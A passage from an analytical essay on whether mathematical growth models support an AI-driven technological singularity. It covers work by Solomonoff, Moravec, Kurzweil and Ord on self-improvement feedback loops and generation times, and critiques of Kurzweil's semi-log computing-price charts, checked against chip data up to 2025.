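Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives a simple reason to expect r = 2. He assumes that while people design AI, its growth is proportional to its present level, A, and to the intelligence of the engineer, which is constant, so growth is exponential. Once AI is the better engineer, A replaces the engineer's intelligence in the equation, and growth becomes proportional to A².

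Kendiukhov illustrates this by assuming that processor performance doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence is a hundred times that of machines. Exponential growth closes the gap in ten years, and the r = 2 curve reaches infinity 2.2 years later. Counting from 2019, this puts the singularity around 2030, which he regards as a lower bound. If the gap is ten times larger, the date moves by less than five years. But the date is this stable because he assumes that machines approach human intelligence exponentially and that processor speed measures how close they are.

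Economists derive the exponent from the productivity of research. As Ord explains, recent models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps, given that they partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, technology, A, grows more slowly than exponentially because its exponent, 1 − β, is below 1.

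If AI systems do the research, the amount of labor also depends on A. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Then the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to A, and replacing L with A changes the exponent to r = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the research returns ratio λ/β is above 1. Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find, and the reply is that AI supplies more labor to find them. Which effect is stronger depends on whether λ or β is larger, and researchers can try to estimate both.

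Ord points out, however, that the substitution makes A a measure of efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor and does not model the growth of intelligence itself. He considers the equation something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff was one of the first to put the feedback loop into equations. He observed that the work of human computer scientists halved the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the next halving would take only two years.

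Ord retells the idea in a simplified form. If researchers are themselves computer programs, doubling the speed of computers doubles the speed of research, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and so on, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum never passes 4 because the time left always equals the length of the doubling just completed. After the first doubling two years are left, and after the second, one year. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. The twentieth takes about two minutes, and in that time the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

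Solomonoff's own equations include money. In them, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, measured so that the human community equals 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. R is annual spending on AI, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

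In the first equation, the community grows by whatever computing power the money buys. In the second, computing power per dollar improves in proportion to the size of the community, and the constant makes it double every four years when c = 1. Together they give

dc/dt = 0.0867(c² − 1) + R

When c is large, the c² term outweighs the others and the equation behaves like the r = 2 case. The community becomes infinite after about four and a half years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21½ years if R is 0.01. With a hundredth of the money, it takes less than five times as long, because the money is needed only to start the feedback loop.

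In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. If the price kept halving, they would cost 100 million forty years later. If the necessary software also existed by then and people spent ten million dollars a year, the size of the community in his equations would reach infinity about 11 years later. He called infinity "a bit high" but thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold in that time.

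The weak point, as Solomonoff said, is the assumption that the cost of computing will keep falling exponentially. His second equation has no term for ideas getting harder to find. The falling productivity of chip research suggests that the constant 0.1733 was already shrinking when he wrote.

### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec separated knowledge from computer speed. He assumed that each equal addition to world knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so that V = exp(W). This makes sense if innovations are independent. A better algorithm might halve the work, a better circuit might double the number of components in a given space, and the two effects multiply.

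He then compared three ways of producing knowledge. If a constant number of people work at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work, dW/dt = V, so V = −1/t, where t is negative and V becomes infinite at t = 0. If people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0.

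Moravec considered the combined case the most realistic of the three, and it implies that a singularity would be hard to see coming. The speed V obeys dV/dt = V + V². While V is small, the first term dominates and growth is almost exactly exponential. If Moore's law means a doubling every 18 months, then eleven years before V becomes infinite, it is less than 1% above the plain exponential curve. About two years before, it is 58% above.

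Moravec admitted that V = exp(W) was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. But W still became infinite at a finite time when he weakened the assumption, making V depend on the exponential of the square root of W, or of its fourth root. The same happened even with V = W², where W = tan(t) becomes infinite at t = π/2. Growth became exponential only when he reduced speed to simple proportion, V = W. The border therefore lay somewhere between W and W², a range where he had expected no singularity.

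He examined that border in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003). Writing an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n, he solved dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) with x starting at 1 and found

x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ

This becomes infinite at t = n. The date is t = 1 when the exponent is 2 and t = 100 when the exponent is 1.01. It moves later as the exponent falls toward 1, but it remains finite until the exponent is exactly 1.

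Moravec then tried growth only slightly faster than proportional, multiplying x by a logarithmic factor instead of raising it to a power. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) has the solution x = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If the factor 1 + log x is squared, x again becomes infinite at a finite date, t = 1.

### Kurzweil's logarithm

Moravec had been discussing these exponents with Vinge and Kurzweil in an exchange the three published as *Singularity math trialogue*. Kurzweil found it hard to justify theoretically a growth rate equal to knowledge (A) raised to a power greater than 1. He preferred growth proportional to A log A.

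Kurzweil's argument, in Sandberg's account, was an analogy with the internet. When the number of users doubles, the network serves twice as many people, which accounts for the factor A. But its value to each user less than doubles, because Kurzweil thought that value was proportional to the logarithm of the number of users. He rejected Bob Metcalfe's rule that a network's total value rises with the square of its size. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil added that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite.

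The analogy gives a reason for the formula, but a network's value to its users is different from the rate at which its members make discoveries. Ord offers a better reason, which is that AI researchers learn a little from each other. If there are A researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. He adds that even modest duplication of work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push growth below this level.

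Kurzweil's appeal to finite resources does not favor his equation over the others. The table compares four quantities that start at 1 with the same initial growth rate.

| t | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x^1.1 | dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | dx/dt = x(1 + log x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 8,103 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 | no value |
| 2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 595 | no value |
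| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | about 10⁶⁴ | no value |
| 10 | 22,026 | no value | about 10⁹⁵⁶⁵ | no value |

At t = 5, the quantity with Kurzweil's logarithm is about 10⁶⁴, while the one with the exponent 1.1, which becomes infinite at a finite time, is only 1,024. Before t = 5.4, the logarithmic quantity passes 10⁹⁰, Kurzweil's figure for the capacity of the universe in calculations per second. A finite universe therefore stops a double exponential as surely as a hyperbola. The table also shows that we can learn little about the historical claim from whether a curve becomes infinite at a finite date, since the curve that doesn't would end human affairs as we know them much sooner.

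### Ord's test for a finite date

Ord asked which feature of a growth equation produces an infinite date. He replaced kAʳ with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A), and calculated how long A takes to climb. If A rises at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes the time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A becomes infinite at the date t* if this integral is finite, and never does if it is infinite. The function also has to stay above zero, or A would stop rising. Mathematicians already knew this test, and Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use its standard name, the Osgood condition, in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Ord's contribution was to show how much it changes the usual picture of an intelligence explosion.

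For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, which is finite. For f(A) = A log A, the time needed to reach a level A grows with log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but without limit. Squaring A doubles log A and therefore adds log 2, or about 0.69, to log(log A). Every squaring therefore takes the same time, so A takes as long to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, so A never reaches it. For f(A) = A(log A)², each squaring takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite.

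Growth proportional to A log A is super-exponential, because its percentage rate keeps rising, but A stays finite at every date. In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, all super-exponential growth makes A infinite at a finite date, so a researcher who uses only that equation will treat super-exponential growth and growth to infinity as the same thing. Ord warns against inferring such a date from growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month. If that pattern continued, A would grow as the exponential of t², which is also finite at every date.

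Infinitely many functions lie between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Multiplying the growth rate A log A by log(log A) gives triple exponential growth, multiplying again by the logarithm of log(log A) gives quadruple exponential growth, and so on. Moravec had found the same sequence in 2003. If the last factor in any of these rates is raised to a power even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

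### How long one trip round the loop takes

The gap looks very narrow as long as the feedback is continuous. But an AI system can't contribute to its successor's successor until someone has trained its successor. Ord compares the process to a microphone placed 30 meters from its loudspeaker. The howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to reach the microphone. A continuous equation describes that well enough, but the steps in AI development may last months or years.

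Ord therefore counts trips round the loop. If Aₙ is the ability after n trips, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose that f(A) = A², that A starts at 1 and that every trip takes a year. The values at the end of each year are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. They grow quickly, but every value is finite because only finitely many trips are completed by any date. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², also starting at 1, reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepwise version has reached 2.

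No choice of f can change this, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total. Shorter trips are not enough either if they never fall below some minimum length, such as a day or a second.

A mathematical singularity is possible only if the generation time, the time one trip takes, shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact conditions. If Tₙ is the length of the nth trip and ΔAₙ is the gain from it, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

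- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

The proof is short. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many trips are complete by any given date, and A is still finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A has a ceiling however many trips there are. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many trips are complete by a certain date, and A has passed every finite level by then.

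Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop in which the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number in about two years and one month. But the total time for all the trips, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … years, is infinite, so A never becomes infinite. In another loop, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. After four trips, which take about as long as in the first loop, A has gained only 2.08, but it becomes infinite after about a century.

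In Solomonoff's example the generation times are 2, 1, ½ and so on, which add up to 4, so the stepwise model still reaches infinity in a finite time. As Ord reports, Moravec also found that the speedup does not have to be exponential. If the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, the generation times add up to about 1.64 times the first, but if it works only n times as fast, they have no finite sum.

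A shrinking doubling time is not enough for a singularity. In the yearly example, A grows from 1,806 to 3,263,442 in the fifth year, which is almost eleven doublings, or one about every five weeks. The doubling time falls toward zero while the generation time stays at one year. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

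Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a continuous equation. In their model, research labor depends on earlier AI systems, because improvements take time to deploy, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the present level. During any period as long as the delay, the workforce consists of systems that existed before the period began, so growth within it is finite. Their example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.39. Without a delay, and with a first doubling of 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after 19 months. With a three-month delay, A never becomes infinite, but its number of digits eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof doesn't cover systems that also have some instantaneous feedback.

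The theorem is certain, but whether generation times can shrink toward zero is an engineering question. Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the training of a model takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to redesign the software that organizes its own work, but he expects such quick improvements to run out soon if nothing else about the system changes.

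If the generation time reaches a minimum and each trip still improves A by a fixed percentage, Ord expects growth to start as an exponential driven by human researchers, become super-exponential as machines take over and the generation time falls, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. This growth would have no mathematical singularity, though Ord thinks that even a constant tenfold speedup could be dangerous.

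### When the form decides the result

Equations show that "machines improve machines" is compatible with growth that slows down, exponential growth, super-exponential growth that stays finite, and growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. They also show which conditions lead to each outcome, such as whether λ exceeds β, which Good could not do with a verbal argument. But researchers choose the functional form before they look at any data, and that choice often determines the result.

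The equation dA/dt = kAʳ has no ceiling for any value of r. Diminishing returns slow growth but never stop it, so the equation cannot describe the halving gains that end at 1.21 times the starting level. To get a ceiling, the modeler has to add a term that subtracts from growth as A becomes large. Li and colleagues therefore call the singularity a property of the idealized power law. In their model, if the rate at which new ideas arrive eventually levels off, there is no date at which A becomes infinite.

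Economists sometimes call exponential growth a knife-edge case, because it requires r to be exactly 1, and any higher value makes A infinite at a finite date. By that reasoning, A log A would be even less likely. Ord replies that this conclusion depends mostly on assuming a power law. Someone who starts with several possible forms, including A log A, has no reason to think it especially unlikely that growth would be faster than exponential but never reach infinity.

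In his appendix, Kurzweil first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so both grow exponentially. He then multiplies the growth of knowledge by the resources society spends on computing, which he assumes grow exponentially on their own, and obtains a double exponential. Sandberg asks why those resources should not also depend on knowledge, since better technology makes society richer. If they did, even slightly, knowledge in the model would become infinite at a finite date.

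Even the effect of chance depends on how the modeler introduces it. Kendiukhov added random shocks to the r = 2 equation that can push A up or down. In one set of simulations, growth that would have exploded after 25 periods without shocks exploded after anywhere from about 26 to 180 periods, and in some runs it had not exploded after 200. Li and colleagues, by contrast, allow only improvements, which arrive at random times, and found that randomness changes the date of the explosion but not whether it happens.

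Past growth can't always show which form is right. In Kendiukhov's model, people do the engineering until AI overtakes them, and during that time growth is exponential whatever happens afterwards. For any observed growth rate and any assumed level of human intelligence, some value of k makes the equation fit. He suggests watching for a change in the growth rate as AI begins to contribute. Good estimates of r would help, but their precision matters a great deal. Li and colleagues show that if someone is certain that r is above 1 but can't rule out values only just above it, the average wait they should expect is infinite, because those values put the date at which growth becomes infinite so far away.

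Sandberg notes that almost any model with increasing returns produces explosive growth, so the existence of many such models is weak evidence that real growth will explode. A model's value as evidence depends on how closely its assumptions match the world.

### Infinity as a sign of breakdown

The astrophysicist Piet Hut objects to the whole approach. *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (Hut, 2017) argues that predictions of a technological singularity are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics. When physicists first pictured the atom as a tiny solar system, they calculated that the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the attraction would be infinite. They concluded that the model was wrong, and over the following decades they developed quantum theory. Hut expects a better theory of gravity to remove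 the singularity at the center of a black hole in the same way. In his view, an infinity is only a hint that some new regularity will set in.

Few people who build these models would disagree with Hut about the infinity. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. They disagree with Hut about how much of the model the breakdown discredits. Ord and Sandberg both reply that a model can be accurate over a limited range. Exponential growth describes many processes well until they level off, and nobody rejects it because it would eventually fill the universe. Similarly, world population followed a hyperbola fairly closely until about 1970 and then departed from it.

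Hut's own examples show that some models break down more widely than others. The solar-system model of the atom failed everywhere, since it predicted that ordinary atoms would collapse almost at once. Newton's law of gravity also gives an infinite force, between two points at zero distance, but it predicts the orbits of planets very well because planets are far from the sun. So a critic can't discredit a growth model just by pointing to its infinity, and has to show that the model fails before the growth becomes important.

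In Solomonoff's model, with spending at ten million dollars a year, the computer science community reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before its size becomes infinite. Even if the equations failed completely at that point, they could still have been right about a hundredfold increase within 11 years. Kendiukhov sees this as an advantage over exponential forecasts, whose dates depend heavily on the threshold chosen. With a doubling every four years, a millionfold increase comes 53 years after a hundredfold one, compared with less than six weeks on Solomonoff's curve.

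Some economists exclude such models in advance because of the infinity. Sandberg cites Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who require that knowledge never become infinite at a finite date and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. The first requirement rules out every r above 1 and the second rules out every r below 1, which leaves only exponential growth (r = 1). Sandberg objects that nobody should expect such an abstract model to hold for all time. The first requirement would also rule out r = 1.1 because of what happens in year 600, even if it fitted the next century better than r = 1.

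The reply to Hut gives a reason not to dismiss these models, but it leaves them incomplete, because the equation dA/dt = kAʳ does not specify where growth levels off. A hyperbola may describe nearly all of the rise if A levels off at a million times its present level, but the same equation, with the same date for A becoming infinite, also describes a process that hardly anyone would notice if A levels off at twice its present level. The height of the ceiling has to come from facts about computers, energy and intelligence.

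## The case from growth curves on a logarithmic scale

A growth equation needs a starting point, an exponent and a ceiling, and all three are hard to measure. Kurzweil avoids estimating the exponent. He plots a century of data on a semi-log chart, finds a regular trend and extends it, unless a physical limit is close. If this works, we can forecast how powerful computers will be without knowing whether λ exceeds β.

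### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. They span five generations of hardware: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, machines built from telephone-style relays, vacuum-tube computers, transistor computers, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, but the price of computing was falling exponentially long before they were invented.

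Kurzweil calls each kind of hardware a paradigm and accepts that each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust its potential. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers eventually could not shrink further without losing the vacuum. Transistors then replaced them and started a new S-curve. Kurzweil argues that the pressure to find a replacement grows as a paradigm nears its limit, so that a series of S-curves adds up to one continuing exponential.

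The usual objection is that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it does for rabbits introduced to a new continent. Kurzweil replied that technology supplies many of its own resources, since each generation of computers gives engineers better tools for designing the next. He agreed that matter and energy set a final limit, but calculated that computing would not come near it this century, though it might within a couple of centuries.

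Four successful replacements in a row are decent evidence that a fifth is possible, but weaker evidence for a law, because other technologies have reached the top of an S-curve and stayed there. Kurzweil concedes that this happened to transport, and explains that people now meet by telephone and video for many purposes that used to require travel. If he is right, the arrival of a new paradigm depends on demand as well as physics.

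### The record since 2001

Kurzweil's 49 machines did not lie on a straight line. Even on the semi-log chart they curved upward, because the doubling time had fallen from three years (1910 to 1950) to two years (1950 to 1966) and then to about one. He fitted a double exponential to them:

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and y is the year. The formula gives about one calculation a day in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000.

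The same three doubling times also fit a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. When a quantity grows along a hyperbola, or a hyperbola raised to any positive power, its doubling time is proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. Doubling times of three years around 1930, two around 1958 and one in 2000 lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in about 2035. In 2001 the data could therefore have supported either Kurzweil's forecast, which is finite at every date, or a forecast of infinite computing power per dollar in about 2035. The two curves have since diverged enough for newer data to test which fits better.

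| Curve | Doubling time in 2000 | Doubling time in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, at the average rate since 1939 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 14 months | 11 months |
| Power of a hyperbola, infinite in 2035 | 12 months | 3½ months |

The exponential has done best. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* combines the sales and prices of 24 kinds of AI chip, and shows that the performance an average dollar bought rose by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% range 1.4 to 2.3). Three years is a short period, and most of the gain came in a burst after mid-2024, when buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. But a longer comparison gives the same doubling time. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016.

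The average in the first row of the table comes from Kurzweil's current chart, which he described in a podcast interview (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*). By his figures, a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys half a trillion on a recent Nvidia chip, a 75-quadrillion-fold increase, or about 56 doublings. Anyone who had predicted in 2001 that the trend was about to end would have been wrong.

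Growth has continued, but it is no longer accelerating. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. At half a trillion per dollar, it buys 5 × 10¹⁴, which is 40 times less, or about 20 times less after adjusting for inflation. At the present pace, $1,000 will not buy the amount he predicted until about 2032 to 2034, nine to eleven years behind his schedule. The delay matters because the shrinking doubling time made the returns "accelerating". *Ray Kurzweil reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (MIT News, 2025) reports a lecture in which he still said that people do not appreciate that the rate of progress is accelerating. The price of computing no longer supports that claim, whether or not progress in general is accelerating.

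Kurzweil thought that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps of carbon nanotubes, would replace flat chips. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), the investor Steve Jurvetson extends Kurzweil's chart and shows the lead passing from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to chips specialized for neural networks, all of which are still integrated circuits. The extrapolation has done better than the theory behind it, since the trend continued without the change of hardware that Kurzweil thought it would need. The graphics chip could be called a new paradigm, but only by a definition loose enough to include almost any improvement.

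The meaning of "a calculation" has changed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia added AI circuits that work with 16-bit numbers alongside the standard 32-bit ones. Shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise, so part of the apparent progress comes from using less precise numbers. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. But its figures, like those in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), use each chip's theoretical top speed and purchase price, and leave out the cost of electricity and cooling.

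### What a straight line can show

A straight line on a semi-log chart shows that a quantity has grown by about the same percentage every year, and the slope gives that percentage. Such charts also make large errors look small. Jurvetson's chart covers an increase by a factor of 10²¹, so if it were printed 21 centimeters tall, a machine half as good as the trend predicts would sit only three millimeters below the line.

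In the table below, all three quantities start at 1. The exponential doubles every ten years, the logistic grows at almost the same rate early on but has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbola equals 100/(100 − t).

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.94 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 32 | 31 | 2 |
| 75 | 181 | 153 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 431 | 301 | 8 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 506 | no value |
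| 150 | 32,768 | 970 | no value |

In year 30 the exponential and the logistic differ by less than 1%, but by year 100 the logistic is only half as large. The logistic falls short of the exponential by almost exactly the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached, so at 5% of its ceiling it is about 5% below the exponential. If measurements are accurate to within 10%, nobody can detect the ceiling until the quantity has reached a tenth of it, when little more than three doublings remain. If they are accurate only to within a factor of two, a straight line on the logarithmic scale is compatible with a ceiling just twice as high as the latest point.

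The hyperbola, which doubles at years 50, 75 and 87.5, is easier to recognize because it bends upward on a logarithmic scale. A line that stays straight is therefore evidence against a mathematical singularity in the plotted quantity. This does not damage Kurzweil's case, since he does not expect anything to become infinite, but a straight line can support the singularity claim only if that claim depends on the quantity reaching a particular level.

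In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that a straight line may be extended into a forecast only on a semi-log chart, and only after checking that the paradigms needed to continue it are available and "will not saturate". This rule is sensible, but it means that a forecast of another thirty years of improvement in computing depends mostly on what engineers and physicists know about chips, because the chart shows only how fast computing has improved so far.

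### A good fit to the wrong curve

Kurzweil prints R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, beside many of his fitted curves. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006), a physicist who makes forecasts from logistic curves, objected that a high R² does not show that the curve is the right one. He gave the example of a line that has a perfect correlation coefficient but plainly misses the trend.

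The logistic in the table illustrates the same point. A straight line fitted on a semi-log chart to its values at ten-year intervals from year 0 to year 100 has an R² of 0.996, although the quantity is already halfway to its ceiling by year 100. Extended to year 150, the line predicts about 16,300, while the true value is 970.

The fitted line never differs from a recorded value by more than a third, and real data are far too scattered to reveal an error of that size. For example, Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2025, one of Google's chips offered 18 times as much performance per dollar as one of Nvidia's. Modis recommends statistics that compare the line's deviations from the data with the expected measurement errors. These are better than R², but they help only if someone knows those errors and also fits the rival curve. In year 30, no statistic could distinguish the two curves.

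Modis also argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that all natural growth is logistic. Kurzweil largely agrees, since he expects computing to level off eventually, so they disagree about the level at which it will do so. Modis explains the slowdown since 2001 better than Kurzweil does. He points out that performance per dollar combines two trends, rising processor performance and falling processor cost, and that if both are logistic, the combination can easily grow more slowly than an exponential.

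### Looking for the knee

Kelly's point that an exponential always seems to be taking off "just about now" is easy to check. If a quantity doubles every ten years, then on an ordinary chart it reaches a tenth of its final height 33 years before the right-hand edge, whether the chart ends in year 100 or year 1,000. The curve always seems to take off within living memory. In his essay, which Veneer Magazine printed together with Kurzweil's reply, Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing such a graph in the 1700s and concluding that the singularity was happening right then. For Kelly the singularity is a mirage that moves along with the observer. (Part of the essay concerns "Countdown to Singularity", Kurzweil's log-log chart of historical milestones, which raises separate problems.)

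Kurzweil accepted the mathematics but replied that he meant a horizon, not an infinity, and that smooth growth still changes the world once it reaches certain levels. The most important level in his argument is the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, which he estimated in four ways, getting answers between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

This answers Kelly's objection, because a threshold derived from studying the brain does not change when the chart is redrawn. Had Franklin known the threshold, he would have seen that his abacus was far below it. Exponential growth also makes the date fairly insensitive to errors in the threshold. Kurzweil's highest estimate is a hundred times his lowest, but if computing power doubles every 1.7 years, the two are only 11 years apart. At half a trillion calculations per dollar, $1,000 of computing has already passed the low estimate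 and should pass the high one in about seven years. Kelly's argument still applies to anyone who dates the singularity from the shape of the curve alone.

Modis made the same complaint about the knee, then tried to calculate the ceiling from it. For three cases of growth, he estimated what percentage of the ceiling had been reached when the growth began to look explosive. For world population he chose 1950, when it stood at 28% of the ceiling he expected. For oil production in the United States he got 10%, and for Moore's law about 3%. He concluded that a ceiling is always less than a hundred times as high as the knee. By that rule, even if the knee for supercomputers comes as late as 2045, they should level off below 10²⁵ operations per second, far short of the 10⁵⁰ that Kurzweil forecasts.

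The rule fails because nobody can define the knee, as Modis himself pointed out. He notes that some historians date the population explosion to the seventeenth century, which changes his 28% to 8%. If the knee in the price of computing came in 2005, when Kurzweil claimed in his book that it was near, the rule has already failed for chips. Their cost-effectiveness rose much more than threefold between 2005 and 2016, and another 37-fold between 2016 and 2025.

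### Faster hardware and better software

The singularity claim is about what machines will do, but a chart of calculations per dollar covers only hardware. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought Kurzweil had confused quantity with quality. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) wrote that computers are getting bigger and faster, but that this does not mean computer science is also improving exponentially.

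Lanier also suspected Kurzweil of choosing points to fit the curve. A pessimist, he wrote, could start with Sputnik, go on to Apollo and the space shuttle, finish with some failed missions to Mars, and prove that space exploration was coming to an end. Kurzweil replied that the trend becomes clearer as he adds machines, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some device from 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. This comparison shows that computing became cheaper, which Lanier had not denied, but not whether it did so exponentially. The choice of machines does affect the curve. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* leaves out thousands of machines that fell below the best of their day, and a line through record-holders can never go down. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to show what the best machine can do. However, one of the records on Jurvetson's chart was a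 prediction for 2026.

Lanier's other example was the dinosaurs, which grew larger in an evolutionary arms race. Extrapolating that trend could have led to the prediction that their descendants would be tall enough to touch the moon. Kurzweil answered that a bigger animal is not always better off, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage. His answer explains why people keep trying to improve computers, but gives no reason to expect that they will keep succeeding.

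Kurzweil agreed with more of Lanier's criticism about software than his charts suggest. He called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. One of his two reasons for expecting the software as well was that programmers are also becoming exponentially more productive. In 1985, speech recognition software with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by 2001 a program with 100,000 words cost $50. But faster computers account for some of that improvement, and he estimated that programmers' productivity doubles only every six years, compared with every year for hardware performance. Over 24 years, those rates would multiply hardware performance by about 17 million and programmers' productivity by 16.

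His other reason was that engineers could copy the software from the brain. Brain scanners were improving exponentially, and he expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He thought the design must be manageable because the human genome, without its repetitions, contains only about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. The brain's wiring holds about a million times more information, which he attributed to partly random growth and to learning.

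In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia. He argued that researchers could not yet answer far easier questions and had no way to estimate the distance to a goal so far beyond them. He added in the comments that Moore's law had essentially ended for single processors, and that further gains would come from running many processors in parallel, which helps less and less with many kinds of problem.

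Aaronson later changed his mind. In a 2022 comment on his blog, he recalled that he used to think it absurd to expect intelligence from hardware alone, because computing cycles are not "magical pixie dust" and people might need centuries of research to learn how to use them. He now thought the idea "contained more rightness than almost anyone imagined" in 2000. Neural networks had turned out to suit parallel chips, and they improved dramatically as companies trained larger ones. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson named Kurzweil among the few people who had foreseen this, although he still found Kurzweil's dates too precise to have come from a sound method. The AI researcher Peter Norvig commented below the post that he also doubted Kurzweil's reasoning, even though Kurzweil's predictions had been better than his own.

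This is the best evidence that the hardware trend is relevant to the singularity claim. Cheap computing did make the software much easier to find, as Kurzweil expected and Lanier and Aaronson did not. But the software came from training networks on enormous amounts of human writing and from new ideas such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and hardly at all from copying the brain region by region. Someone who extended Kurzweil's chart in 2001 could have calculated roughly how much computing $1,000 would buy today, but not what people would use it for. Aaronson points out that researchers still cannot predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. The chart can also underestimate progress. Our World in Data notes that better algorithms often bring large speedups on the same hardware.

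## The charge that the claim cannot be tested

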